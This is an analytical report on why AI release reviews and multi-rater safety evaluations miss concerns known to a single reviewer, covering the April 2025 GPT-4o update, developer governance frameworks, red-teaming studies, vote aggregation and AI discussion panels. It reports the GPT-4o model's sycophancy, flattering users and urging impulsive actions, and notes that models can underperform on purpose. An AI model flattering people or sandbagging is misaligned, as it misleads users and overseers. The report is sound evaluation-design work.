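Reviewers can have enough time to follow up on each other's concerns. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues) examined six red-teaming exercises, and in two of them testing lasted six or seven months before release. If a tester writes down a concern in the first month, a colleague can still read it in the fifth and try to reproduce it.

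A hidden profile also rarely arises by chance. Each of the four invented reviewers knows all three reassuring facts and one of the four concerns. If each had instead received four of the seven facts at random, a given reviewer would hold more reassuring facts than concerns in only four of the 35 possible combinations, or 11% of the time. All four reviewers would do so about once in 6,000 reviews. On this argument, the situation in the experiments hardly ever occurs unless someone arranges it.

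### How specialised work and restricted access divide the facts

Reviewers learn facts through their jobs, which developers divide by subject, so the facts are not spread among them at random. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists separate outside assessments of long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. Testers' access also differed. Some could use versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and several organisations could read its written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. A tester who couldn't read the reasoning could run the same test without finding this out.

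Outside testers may also be unable to share findings with each other. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and the contract excerpts that OpenAI published treat a tester's own results as confidential. A tester who finds a fault in an unreleased model therefore can't freely tell another testing organisation about it. OpenAI can pass the finding on, but only OpenAI has all the results. Subject experts who try out a model report through structured surveys, so a concern that the questions don't cover may go unrecorded.

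Inside the companies, security rules can have a similar effect. In October 2024, Anthropic set out plans for several clearance levels and role-based access to sensitive data, including training techniques. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced "expanded internal information segmentation". These measures protect company secrets from thieves and disloyal insiders, and they needn't stop reviewers from sharing test results. But a tester who doesn't know what changed in a model's training may not recognise what she is seeing.

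How a developer divides risk work among teams also matters. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), based on a Financial Times report, reports that biological and cyber risks now have separate owners in existing teams, so that "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI denies having disbanded the team and told the outlet that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. The head of safety could then combine their findings, provided she hears the details and not just each leader's conclusion. TNW also gives the case for dividing the work, which is that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with the engineers can act on them.

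Specialisation leaves some facts known to only one member, but a hidden profile also requires the shared facts to favour the wrong decision. Ordinary reporting can cause this, because average scores are easy to circulate and a fault that appears in one conversation out of 50 barely changes an average. The whole panel then knows that the scores are good, while only one tester knows about the faulty conversation.

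### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a warning that failed to stop a release involves GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please its users. It flattered them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's own account of what happened:

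1. Developers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model in training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up.
2. Automated tests of the combined model, including tests of its behaviour, generally looked good. None of the tests required before deployment measured sycophancy.
3. Experienced staff tried the model in conversation, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some were concerned about its changed tone and style, and some said it felt "slightly off". Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
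4. A small number of users tried the update, and the results suggested that they liked it.
5. The company considered whether to hold back the update because of the testers' doubts, and decided to launch.
6. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

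The testers spoke up, and the decision-makers heard them but gave more weight to the other evidence, so this was not a pure hidden profile. A rule giving every tester a turn to speak would have changed little, because the company already knew that some were uneasy.

Some relevant knowledge did stay elsewhere in the company, however. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work hadn't become part of the checks before deployment. To that extent the case resembles a hidden profile, because the testers had noticed that something was "slightly off" and one of those researchers might have been able to tell them what it was.

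### Whether anyone combined the testers' impressions

OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone brought the testers together or counted how many were uneasy. The count matters because a vague impression can be weak evidence from one person but much stronger evidence from several. Suppose a tester has a 60% chance of finding a model slightly off if it is sycophantic and a 40% chance if it isn't. If the initial probability of sycophancy is 50%, one uneasy tester raises it to 60%. If ten testers form their impressions separately, the probability rises to 92% when eight are uneasy but only 69% when six are, and "some expert testers" could describe either number.

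Counting would still have missed the testers' reasons. In a hypothetical case, one tester sees the model praise a foolish business plan, another sees it side with a user in a family quarrel, and a third sees it encourage someone to stop a treatment. Each might report only that the tone seemed wrong, though comparing the three conversations would make the pattern easy to name. The real testers may have had nothing so specific to show, but asking each of them for the conversation that bothered them most would have been an easy way to find out.

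The good user results were poor evidence against the testers' doubts. The update had rewarded the model for earning users' approval, and the trial measured success partly by that same approval, including thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on such a trial because it flattered them. OpenAI nevertheless describes the positive signals from users as the reason it launched.

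A company that withheld every update somebody disliked might never release one. Whether the decision-makers were unreasonable depends partly on how often testers had felt the same about earlier updates that turned out well, and the company gives no figures for this. It also wrote its account a week after the launch, when everyone knew which signal had been right.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised changes.

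| What OpenAI promised | What it might have changed in April |
|---|---|
| To treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even without exact measurements | The testers' doubts could have stopped the update |
| To give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision | The doubts would have counted for more against the user trial |
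| To add tests for sycophancy and improve its automated tests and user trials | A score could have backed up the vague impression |
| To check more closely whether models follow its published principles | The principles already discouraged sycophancy, so a good check could have caught it |
| To let interested users try some models early and comment directly | More people could have described what was wrong |
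| To announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Users would have known what to watch for, but the launch would have gone ahead |

Most of these changes would help once a warning has reached the decision-makers, but none would have testers compare their observations before the company decides.

### From the tester to the board

For the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, OpenAI uses a more formal process. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report, along with any "noteworthy observations" that affect how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper testing or an outside expert's opinion. The group sends its recommendations and reasons to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision. The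 board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it where necessary. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Details can be lost at each handover. Suppose the privacy reviewer's concern about a leaked address went through this process. Whoever compiles the report might reasonably decide that it isn't noteworthy, because it doesn't change the interpretation of a biology test. The advisory group may then mention it briefly or not at all. According to OpenAI, the board committee learns about major releases from briefings by the company's leadership, although it also has regular contact with the safety and security teams.

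If a concern had an 80% chance of surviving each step, it would reach the leadership 64% of the time (0.8²) and the board committee 51% of the time (0.8³). All four reviewers' concerns would reach the committee in about 7% of cases. The calculation underestimates these chances if the leadership reads the full report or the committee asks for it, as each may. It also leaves out a check available to employees but not to outside testers. Employees can request a summary of the results and of the group's recommendation, so a tester on the staff could notice that her finding had disappeared.

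More recent rules also leave the final decision to judgment. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold involves "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is sensible, since no formula could weigh a test score against an expert's unease. But people can weigh only the evidence they receive, and the company is allowed, but not required, to consult outside experts.

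Anthropic's procedure could bring a concern to decision-makers even if the main report summarizes it poorly. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, then other staff comment on gaps and weak methods. Their feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide, then share the report and the feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

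A reviewer who thinks the draft has played down her finding can therefore object in a comment, which the decision-makers should see. At least 200 employees also receive the final report without redactions, so many people could notice an omission. The protection is weaker for a fault the report never mentions, because someone who knows about it has to read the draft and realise it belongs there.

Two details of the policy limit how well it would work as a release review. First, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model, though it also separately analyses any new model that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. Second, when outsiders review a report, Anthropic may give them different sections according to their expertise. At least one outsider sees each section, but possibly no outsider sees them all. A reviewer with the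 cybersecurity section and another with the section on misaligned behaviour could each find the risk acceptable without knowing what the other had read.

Google has published less about how a concern moves upward. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models, while other reviews cover the products built on them. A council of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board advises on longer-term questions. One specialist red team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, or about seven a week. No member of a launch forum could absorb that many exercises in detail, so someone has to choose what to pass on.

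In the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research group GovAI welcomes several changes in the April 2026 version of the company's rules for severe risks but finds the section on governance thin. Google mentions procedures for escalating a concern without explaining how they work, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. The company may well have clear internal rules that it hasn't published.

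Google DeepMind (2025) explained that, before the general release of models with certain dangerous capabilities, a governance body reviews a safety case, which is an argument that the developer has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A good safety case deals openly with contrary evidence. Still, its writers set out to show that the model is safe enough, and preference-consistent evaluation could lead them to leave out a lone report that seems weak to them.

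| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document for decision-makers | Capabilities Report, with a further report on safeguards | Risk Report, with staff feedback | Safety case, in the 2025 description |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designate, after the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum, for model releases |
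| Who oversees the decision | A board committee, and the board can reverse it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not clear from the published framework |
| Where a lone concern is most likely to drop out | Compiling the report, or summarising it for the next level | Drafting, if nobody who knows of the concern comments | Choosing which test results to pass on |

All three routes mainly concern severe or catastrophic risks, so a sycophantic personality or a leaked address could fall outside them even if they work well. OpenAI doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group in its account of the GPT-4o decision.

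### Whether the advisory group should be able to block a release

OpenAI's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. The framework says the group can't "filibuster", or hold up a decision by withholding its advice. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) calls on the company to remove leadership's ability to override the group. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and a panel of seven outside experts graded nine AI companies for the index. The index makes a related criticism of Google DeepMind, saying it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

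The proposal would address cases where the group accepts a warning but the executive rejects it. An executive who answers for revenue and launch dates has reasons to accept a risk that a safety group would not, and a binding decision by the group would prevent the executive from doing so. It would also make the group's failures more harmful, because if the advisers never hear about a fault, their approval would be just as mistaken but carry more authority.

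Giving advisers a veto could also undo any advantage of separating advice from decision, because they would have to settle on a common position and might start looking for a majority sooner. A developer could keep the benefits of both arrangements by letting the group block a release but requiring it to send each member's findings and reasons to the board. The board could then see whether a unanimous approval rested on the same few facts.

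For the GPT-4o update, a veto would have mattered only if the group had reviewed it and taken the testers' side.

### Who sits on a red team and what it reports

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, including tests of early versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference. The teams consisted of selected experts, members of the public recruited online or at an event, or language models. Each type of team tended to find different things.

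Recruits from the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task. They concentrated on areas where they could quickly get a harmful answer, so more complicated risks may have gone untested. Experts had more time and freedom and explored their own subjects in greater depth. Testing by language models relied on software trained to recognise only certain kinds of offensive text.

These differences affect whether a hidden profile is likely. If a hundred people all try the easiest attacks, they will mostly find the same faults. Those faults will be widely known, but discussion cannot bring out the harder ones because nobody has found them. Four experts in separate fields are more likely to find the harder faults, but each fault may be known to only one of them.

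Feffer and colleagues suggest mixing experts with other participants. Where both groups test the same things, a second person could confirm some faults, but other things would go untested.

Reporting varied as much as membership, with no standard requirements for what a red team should disclose. Only three of the six exercises led to the publication of specific harmful examples. For one of these, the developer released all 38,961 recorded attacks. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a published attack can help attackers. But when a developer gives few details, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed a tester's concern, judged it minor or forgot it.

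Every exercise found problematic behaviour, including harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers instead proposed or made changes to reduce the harm. That may often have been the right response, so the finding doesn't show that anyone ignored a decisive warning. The sample is also small and comes from public reports, and a company that abandoned a model might never publish the tests behind that decision.

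Feffer and colleagues suspect a structural problem. Internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while outside teams are more willing to recommend it but usually lack the power to enforce the recommendation. Members' reasons for staying silent and the limits of their authority would thus both make a release less likely to be blocked.

In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, and found that most red-teaming exercises follow four steps. Organisers assemble a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to provoke bad behaviour, and analyse the evidence to improve the model and test later ones. Testers may talk during an exercise, but comparing findings isn't one of the steps. If testers don't compare them, whoever analyses the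 evidence has to notice when one tester's odd result explains another's.

Singh and colleagues also argue that red teamers should examine the organisation that builds a model as well as the model itself, as red teams in other fields do. Such a team could invent a fault, report it through the normal channels and see how far up the company the report gets.

### How often hidden profiles occur in practice

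Neither the developers' policies nor Feffer and colleagues' six cases show what each reviewer knew before hearing from the others, so they can't show how often hidden profiles occur. Feffer and colleagues propose many questions for organisers of future exercises, including questions about the testers' expertise, their incentives and who will read the reports. It would also be useful to ask how many testers saw each fault and whether they compared their findings.

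Until someone collects such information, any estimate of how often hidden profiles occur depends on assumptions. Suppose everyone on a panel knows the same three reassuring facts, each reviewer has some chance of finding one concern that nobody else finds, and all facts count equally. Every reviewer then leans towards release, and a hidden profile arises whenever the panel has at least four concerns in total.

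| Chance that a reviewer finds a separate concern | Hidden profiles with four reviewers | Hidden profiles with ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% of reviews | 12% of reviews |
| 50% | 6% of reviews | 83% of reviews |

The range is too wide for plausibility alone to settle the argument. The figures for ten reviewers are probably too high, because a larger panel would usually share more than three reassuring facts. Real concerns also differ in weight, and a single decisive one would instead lead the reviewer who knew of it to object alone. The problem may almost never arise for a small panel reviewing a sound model, but it could arise regularly for a large, specialised panel reviewing a troubled one.

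A developer could measure how often its panels face hidden profiles without much extra work. Before conferring, each reviewer would give a record-keeper a list of findings and a provisional verdict. The record-keeper would later check which findings only one reviewer had, which came up in discussion, and which reached the decision-maker. A separate group would read every finding and give its own verdict, as in the full-information condition of hidden-profile experiments. If most provisional verdicts favoured release but the fully informed group opposed it, the panel probably faced a hidden profile. Several fully informed groups would be better than one, since fully informed people can disagree.

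A developer would need many reviews to rule the problem out. If it found no hidden profile in 40 of them, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 7%.

Studying known failures would be quicker. OpenAI already provides for retrospectives after safety incidents when needed, and investigators could ask who had seen signs of the fault before release and whom they had told. The answers can be informative, as they were in the GPT-4o case. But this would find only warnings that preceded failures, so investigators would also need to ask how many similar warnings preceded releases that went well.

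## What votes, averages and adjudication lose in multi-rater evaluation

Discussion causes many of the failures described so far. Members announce their preferences, repeat what everybody knows and stop once they have a majority. A developer could avoid these problems by having raters work alone and combining their answers with a formula. But a formula can combine only what raters submit, and a label leaves out most of what a rater knows.

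### When a majority is usually right

The case for voting goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) summarise it in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, a majority of fallible people is almost certain to be right if there are enough of them, they judge independently and each is at least somewhat informed. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. The majority's accuracy drops to 32% if each rater is right only 40% of the time, and adding more such raters lowers it further.

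Errors aren't independent if they have a common cause. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of radiologists who diagnose a patient from the same X-ray, so a poor image can mislead all of them. Raters of an AI output read the same text and often the same guidelines. If the guidelines don't mention a type of fault, every rater may miss it, and their agreement will look like strong evidence that the output is safe.

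Raters can also be competent in general but unable to spot one kind of defect. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) note in *Cicero* that combining answers often fails on the hardest questions, where most people are wrong.

### A defect that one rater in five can recognise

Suppose an AI model recommends a dangerous dose of a rarely prescribed drug, and only a fifth of raters would recognise the mistake. Five raters, chosen at random, judge the output. If nobody flags it by chance, the probability that at least three of them do so is

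10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

If five raters each have an independent 20% chance of flagging a mistake, the probability that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Those who do flag it are nearly always outvoted.

The developer could instead send an output for review if any rater flags it. But raters also flag outputs that have nothing wrong with them. If each of the five raters independently flags 5% of clean outputs, 23% of clean outputs will go to review (1 − 0.95⁵).

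| Flags needed to send an output for review | Defective outputs sent | Clean outputs sent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 23% |
| Two | 26% | 2.3% |
| Three (a majority) | 5.8% | 0.1% |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs have the defect. Reviewing every output that at least one rater flagged would find 13 of them, but would require checking about 235 outputs. Majority rule would send only about two outputs for review, one defective and one clean. Checking 235 outputs is reasonable if the defect is lethal advice, but probably not if it is clumsy phrasing.

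Hiring more raters doesn't help a majority vote catch the defect. With 15 raters, the chance that most recognise it falls to 0.4%. The chance that at least one does rises to 96%, but 54% of clean outputs would also get at least one flag.

The reviewer has to recognise the defect too. If reviewers come from the same pool as the raters and know only that someone flagged the output, they will spot the dangerous dose a fifth of the time. The procedure would then catch about 13% of the defective outputs instead of 67%. With a short note from the rater, such as "this is ten times the usual dose", the reviewer would know what to check.

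### Clues that no rater can use alone

In that example, at least one rater knows enough to object. Now suppose a user who takes the antidepressant sertraline asks an AI model for a natural way to feel calmer, and the model suggests a brand of herbal tea. One rater knows that the tea contains St John's wort but thinks the herb is harmless. Another knows that St John's wort can interact dangerously with sertraline but doesn't know it is in the tea. All five raters mark the reply as safe.

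Like the four reviewers deciding on a release, the five raters have the necessary facts between them, but none has a reason to object. They all label the output "safe", so no voting rule can detect this defect from their labels. Sending every flagged output for review wouldn't help either, because nobody has flagged this one.

Written reasons would help only if the form asked for more than an explanation of each flag. A question such as "What did you notice that other raters might not know?" could prompt the first rater to mention the St John's wort, but someone who knew about the interaction would still have to read the answer.

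### Weighting votes by confidence

A more sophisticated formula gives more weight to raters who are surer. If a rater has a probability *c* of being right, the best weight for her vote is the logarithm of her odds, log(*c*/(1 − *c*)), provided that raters judge independently and know how reliable they are. Meyen and colleagues give the example of one person who is 76% sure that a suspect is innocent and two who are each 51% sure that he is guilty. A majority vote finds him guilty. A weighted vote finds him innocent, because the first person's vote has a weight of 1.15 and the others have 0.04 each.

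Meyen and colleagues tested this with seven groups of three students. Each student saw a different rapid sequence of red and blue discs and judged whether a fair coin or a biased one had produced it. The groups then discussed their answers and chose the better-supported one in 76.2% of trials. The weighted formula did so equally often, and a simple majority would have done so in 66.7%.

The advantage over majority voting is probably smaller in everyday use, because the researchers designed half the trials so that one confident student should outweigh the other two. Each student also had separate evidence of the same kind and could tell roughly how strong it was.

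In a hidden profile, weighting by confidence can make matters worse. Suppose four reviewers share three facts that favour release, and each also knows a different fact against it. If each fact doubles the odds in the direction it points, each reviewer puts the odds at 4 to 1 for release and is 80% confident. The formula multiplies the four reviewers' odds, which counts each shared fact four times, and gets 256 to 1, or 99.6% confidence in release. Together, the seven facts give odds of 2 to 1 against release.

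Raters who can't recognise a defect may also not know that they can't. If one rater is 99% sure that the drug dose is dangerous and the other four are each 70% sure that the reply is safe, the weighted vote goes against the reply, but it goes in favour if those four are each 80% sure.

Bahrami and colleagues had pairs of people judge faint visual differences together. Pairs with similar ability did better than their better member did alone, but pairs with very different abilities did not. The researchers suggest that a person's stated confidence combines the strength of their evidence with their own reliability, and their partner can't tell the two apart. A developer could partly solve this in a review panel by testing raters on outputs with known defects and weighting their votes by their record on each kind of defect.

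### Disagreement from knowledge, values and error

When only one rater flags an output, her flag deserves attention if she knows something the others don't, less if she misread the output, and a different kind of attention if she has stricter standards. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which comes from mistakes and unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from raters' beliefs and experiences. Finding hidden knowledge also requires separating factual knowledge from value judgments within that signal. A rater may think a joke is cruel or know that a dose is lethal, but others can look up only whether the dose is lethal.

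Most labelling tasks use only three to five raters per conversation, too few to study how opinions vary. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 chatbot conversations. Raters in India and the United States judged another 990, giving about 70 ratings for each. The researchers kept the individual ratings and recorded raters' backgrounds, so that others could compare groups and try different ways of combining the answers.

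*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with 637 raters and 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images. Agreement among raters was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. This understates how much people usually agree, because the researchers chose images that had divided earlier raters.

When raters scored how harmful they personally found a picture, the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 0.57. A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference, so a rater's group is a poor guide to her opinion of a particular picture. The probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when raters estimated the harm to others. Some of these differences may reflect knowledge rather than values, since a person has to understand a cultural reference to see why it is insulting.

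Experts don't necessarily agree more than other raters do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. Despite 90 minutes of training on the scales, inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. Replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts were among the most disputed, so average scores were among the least trustworthy for replies that could do the most harm.

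The sharpest disagreement was over whether a reply made the AI model's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the model reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the model suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. This psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4. The stricter one gave 163 of those a 2, and averaging the two scores gives a 3, which reflects neither standard.

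Averages can also hide how serious a concern is. On a harm scale of 1 to 5, scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5 and scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 both average 1.8. The first set may mean that one rater found a lethal error, while the second may mean that most raters found the tone slightly unpleasant.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists' disagreements reflect different clinical philosophies, which better measurement can't remove. This seems right for the disagreement over reminding users that the model is an AI, because the developer has to choose a standard. But some of the disagreement involved questions of fact. One psychiatrist valued warmth because a person who gets a cold reply may close the chat and not try again. The strictest psychiatrist warned that a reply suited to one culture could be wrong for another. Researchers could test both claims, and a colleague who hadn't considered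 them might change a score after hearing them.

Other disagreements come from mistakes. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares human raters with AI models that read detailed written definitions. On conversations about non-violent crime, three humans were not unanimous about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% for three AI models. The paper also examines 91 cases in which the human and AI majorities disagreed about the user's intent, and identifies two systematic kinds of human error. The AI models' greater agreement doesn't by itself prove them right, since they may share mistakes.

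Raters may disagree because the output itself is unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* finds that AI models disagree with humans, and with each other, most on the texts that divide humans. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or instructions. However, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports generally strong agreement on how harmful AI replies were, though raters varied more on replies from GPT-5 and the Claude Sonnet models than on those from GPT-4o.

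Labels alone rarely show which kind of disagreement a panel has, and the raters' reactions to each other's reasons are more informative. A rater who misread the output will usually withdraw her flag after rereading the output. One who knows something the others don't can show them the evidence, which may change their minds. If they all accept the same facts and still disagree, they probably have different values or interpret the instructions differently.

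### What adjudication recovers

Medical research has measured what a majority vote can miss. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The specialists first worked alone, then discussed every image with any disagreement until they reached a consensus.

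By consensus, 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. Individually, the specialists had caught between 74% and 82% of these cases. A majority vote caught 88%, and the specialists identified the remaining 25 only through discussion. In 22 of those 25, the majority had seen no disease. Discussion also lowered the grades of ten images that the majority had wrongly rated moderate or worse.

This setting suited adjudication because a specialist could point to a spot on the image and ask the others to look again. Krause and colleagues compared the consensus with a majority vote by three other eye doctors. The two differed most often because the majority had missed tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Marks from dust or the camera lens that resembled disease were another frequent cause. The specialists also found that the official grades were ambiguous in places, and many of their disagreements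 disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions.

The comparison somewhat favors adjudication. Krause and colleagues scored the votes against the specialists' consensus, so the consensus was right by definition, even if one specialist had persuaded the other two to accept a wrong grade. If all three had given an image the same wrong grade, they would never have discussed it.

Adjudication takes a lot of time, but a developer doesn't have to use it for everything. Krause and colleagues substantially improved their image-reading algorithm by using adjudicated grades for a set of images only 0.22% as large as the training set.

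The rule for choosing what to adjudicate matters as much as the discussion. In the first two stages of *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, two annotators discuss every disagreement, and a senior researcher decides if they can't settle it. In the third stage, three raters vote, and the senior researcher steps in only if all three choose different labels, which happened for 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%). If two raters outvoted the third, the rules didn't require anyone to ask the third why, whereas the retina specialists would have discussed the item.

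### Discussion among annotators

Chen and colleagues tested whether a live conversation does more than a written reason. Online workers judged whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules were subtle. For example, a national official counts as living in her country, but a city official doesn't automatically count as living in the city. Some workers read one counter-argument by someone else and could then change their answer. Others chatted with a worker who had given the opposite answer.

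Reading a counter-argument raised workers' average accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, and chatting with a partner raised it by 16.7. In the chats, workers could ask what their partner meant and respond to the particular mistake. But a chat took 225 seconds of worker time on average, compared with 14 seconds for reading a counter-argument and reconsidering, so written counter-arguments may be the better choice for a large set of routine outputs.

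Learning that others disagree may not be enough to make raters more accurate. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, used the same kind of task and another in which workers judged whether product reviews were sarcastic. On the task about places, workers who discussed their disagreements became more accurate. The researchers found no such improvement among workers who only saw how others had voted or only had a second chance to answer, though these comparison groups were small.

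After discussion, groups adopted the majority's answer in about half of the cases where two workers had disagreed with a third. The other half includes cases that stayed unresolved, so the lone worker prevailed less than half the time. Workers could declare a case "irresolvable", and each gave a final answer separately, which probably made it easier to hold out.

These results suggest that discussion can help when one rater notices something in the text that others overlooked, but it may help less when a rater relies on specialist knowledge. When workers thought a case needed more expertise, groups that reached agreement were less likely to have the correct answer. Everyone had the same text and rules, so the experiments didn't test how well raters combine facts like those about the tea and the antidepressant.

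An AI model could make discussion cheaper by taking the place of the other rater. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025) used a language model to question annotators about their labels and encourage them to consider alternatives. The model could remind a rater of something she had overlooked, but it couldn't tell her what another rater knew unless it already had that information or was given the other rater's comments.

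### Matching the method to the disagreement

Each way of combining judgments keeps some information and discards the rest.

| Method | What it keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common verdict | A lone rater's discovery, and everyone's reasons |
| Average score | The overall level of concern | Whether one rater saw a grave fault or several saw a slight one |
| Confidence-weighted vote | A strong opinion held by few raters | The reasons, and any warning that raters are confident because of the same facts |
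| Review after any flag | Every individual objection | Defects that nobody flags, and much of the reviewers' time |
| Written reasons | The evidence behind a label, and partial clues if the form asks for them | The chance to question the writer |
| Adjudication by discussion | Evidence that raters can explain and check together | The original split, unless someone records it, and errors on which all raters agreed |

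In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried to choose a remedy for each item by separately measuring how unsure individual raters were and how much raters disagreed with each other. When individuals were unsure, the researchers supplied more context, such as the post a comment replied to. When raters disagreed, the researchers had people discuss the item and write clearer guidelines.

When raters judged online comments that might be toxic, context reduced uncertainty by 26% among the 10% of comments they were least sure about. Guidelines drawn from discussion reduced disagreement by 11% among the most disputed 10%. But adding context to every comment increased disagreement by about 4%, perhaps because it gave raters more to interpret differently. The benefit of choosing a remedy for each comment was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers included comments that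 had needed no remedy.

A developer could apply the same idea to safety ratings. It would settle routine questions of style by majority vote, but send any flag for a severe harm, along with the rater's reason, to a reviewer with the relevant expertise. If the raters had different values, the developer would keep the full range of scores and decide openly which standard to apply.

This would still miss the reply about the herbal tea, which all five raters marked as safe. To find such cases, the developer could have raters discuss a random sample of outputs that nobody had flagged, with each rater first saying what they had noticed. If each discussion took four minutes, a panel could cover 100 outputs in less than seven hours.

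## Whether panels of AI reviewers pool information better

At seven hours of discussion per 100 outputs, human panels can review a sample, but not everything a developer wants to check. AI models could discuss far more outputs, and they might also share their findings more freely than people do.

Developers use several models as judges in the hope that each will catch errors the others miss. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, describe this as the general appeal of multi-agent systems, in which several AI models, or several copies of one, propose answers and criticise each other's. They also cite studies in which discussion did no better than a single well-prompted model, or reinforced errors the models shared.

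There is good reason to expect AI reviewers to be more forthcoming than human ones. An AI reviewer that finds the leaked address has no bonus that depends on the launch. It doesn't tire during a long meeting, and it isn't junior to anyone unless its instructions say so. It can have its test log available throughout, and a developer can tell every model to disclose everything. If panels miss what one member knows mainly because of fatigue, rank, forgetting and self-interest, AI panels should rarely have this problem.

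### Hidden profiles for AI groups

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado tested AI groups on HiddenBench, a collection of 65 hidden-profile tasks. They adapted five tasks from earlier experiments on people and wrote three themselves. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, generated 200 more, and the researchers kept the 57 that it usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only one member's share.

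In one task, four agents (models that each have their own information) decide where to evacuate a village. The facts all four have make two towns look better than a nearby hill. One agent has read that the river level is just below the bridge to the first town, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third has read that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the second town, and the fourth that a huge fire has blocked the truck. No clue rules out a town by itself, but the first two together rule out the first town and the last two rule out the second. Human raters faced the same kind of problem with the herbal tea and the antidepressant.

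The researchers didn't tell the agents that their information differed, and limited each turn to one or two sentences. In the February 2026 version of the study, which covers 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts.

Before discussion, no model was right more than 22% of the time. Discussion helped most models, but the gains varied widely. Groups running Gemini 2.5 Pro were right 67% of the time afterward, while groups running GPT-5 Nano didn't improve. Models that did well alone with all the facts didn't reliably do well in groups.

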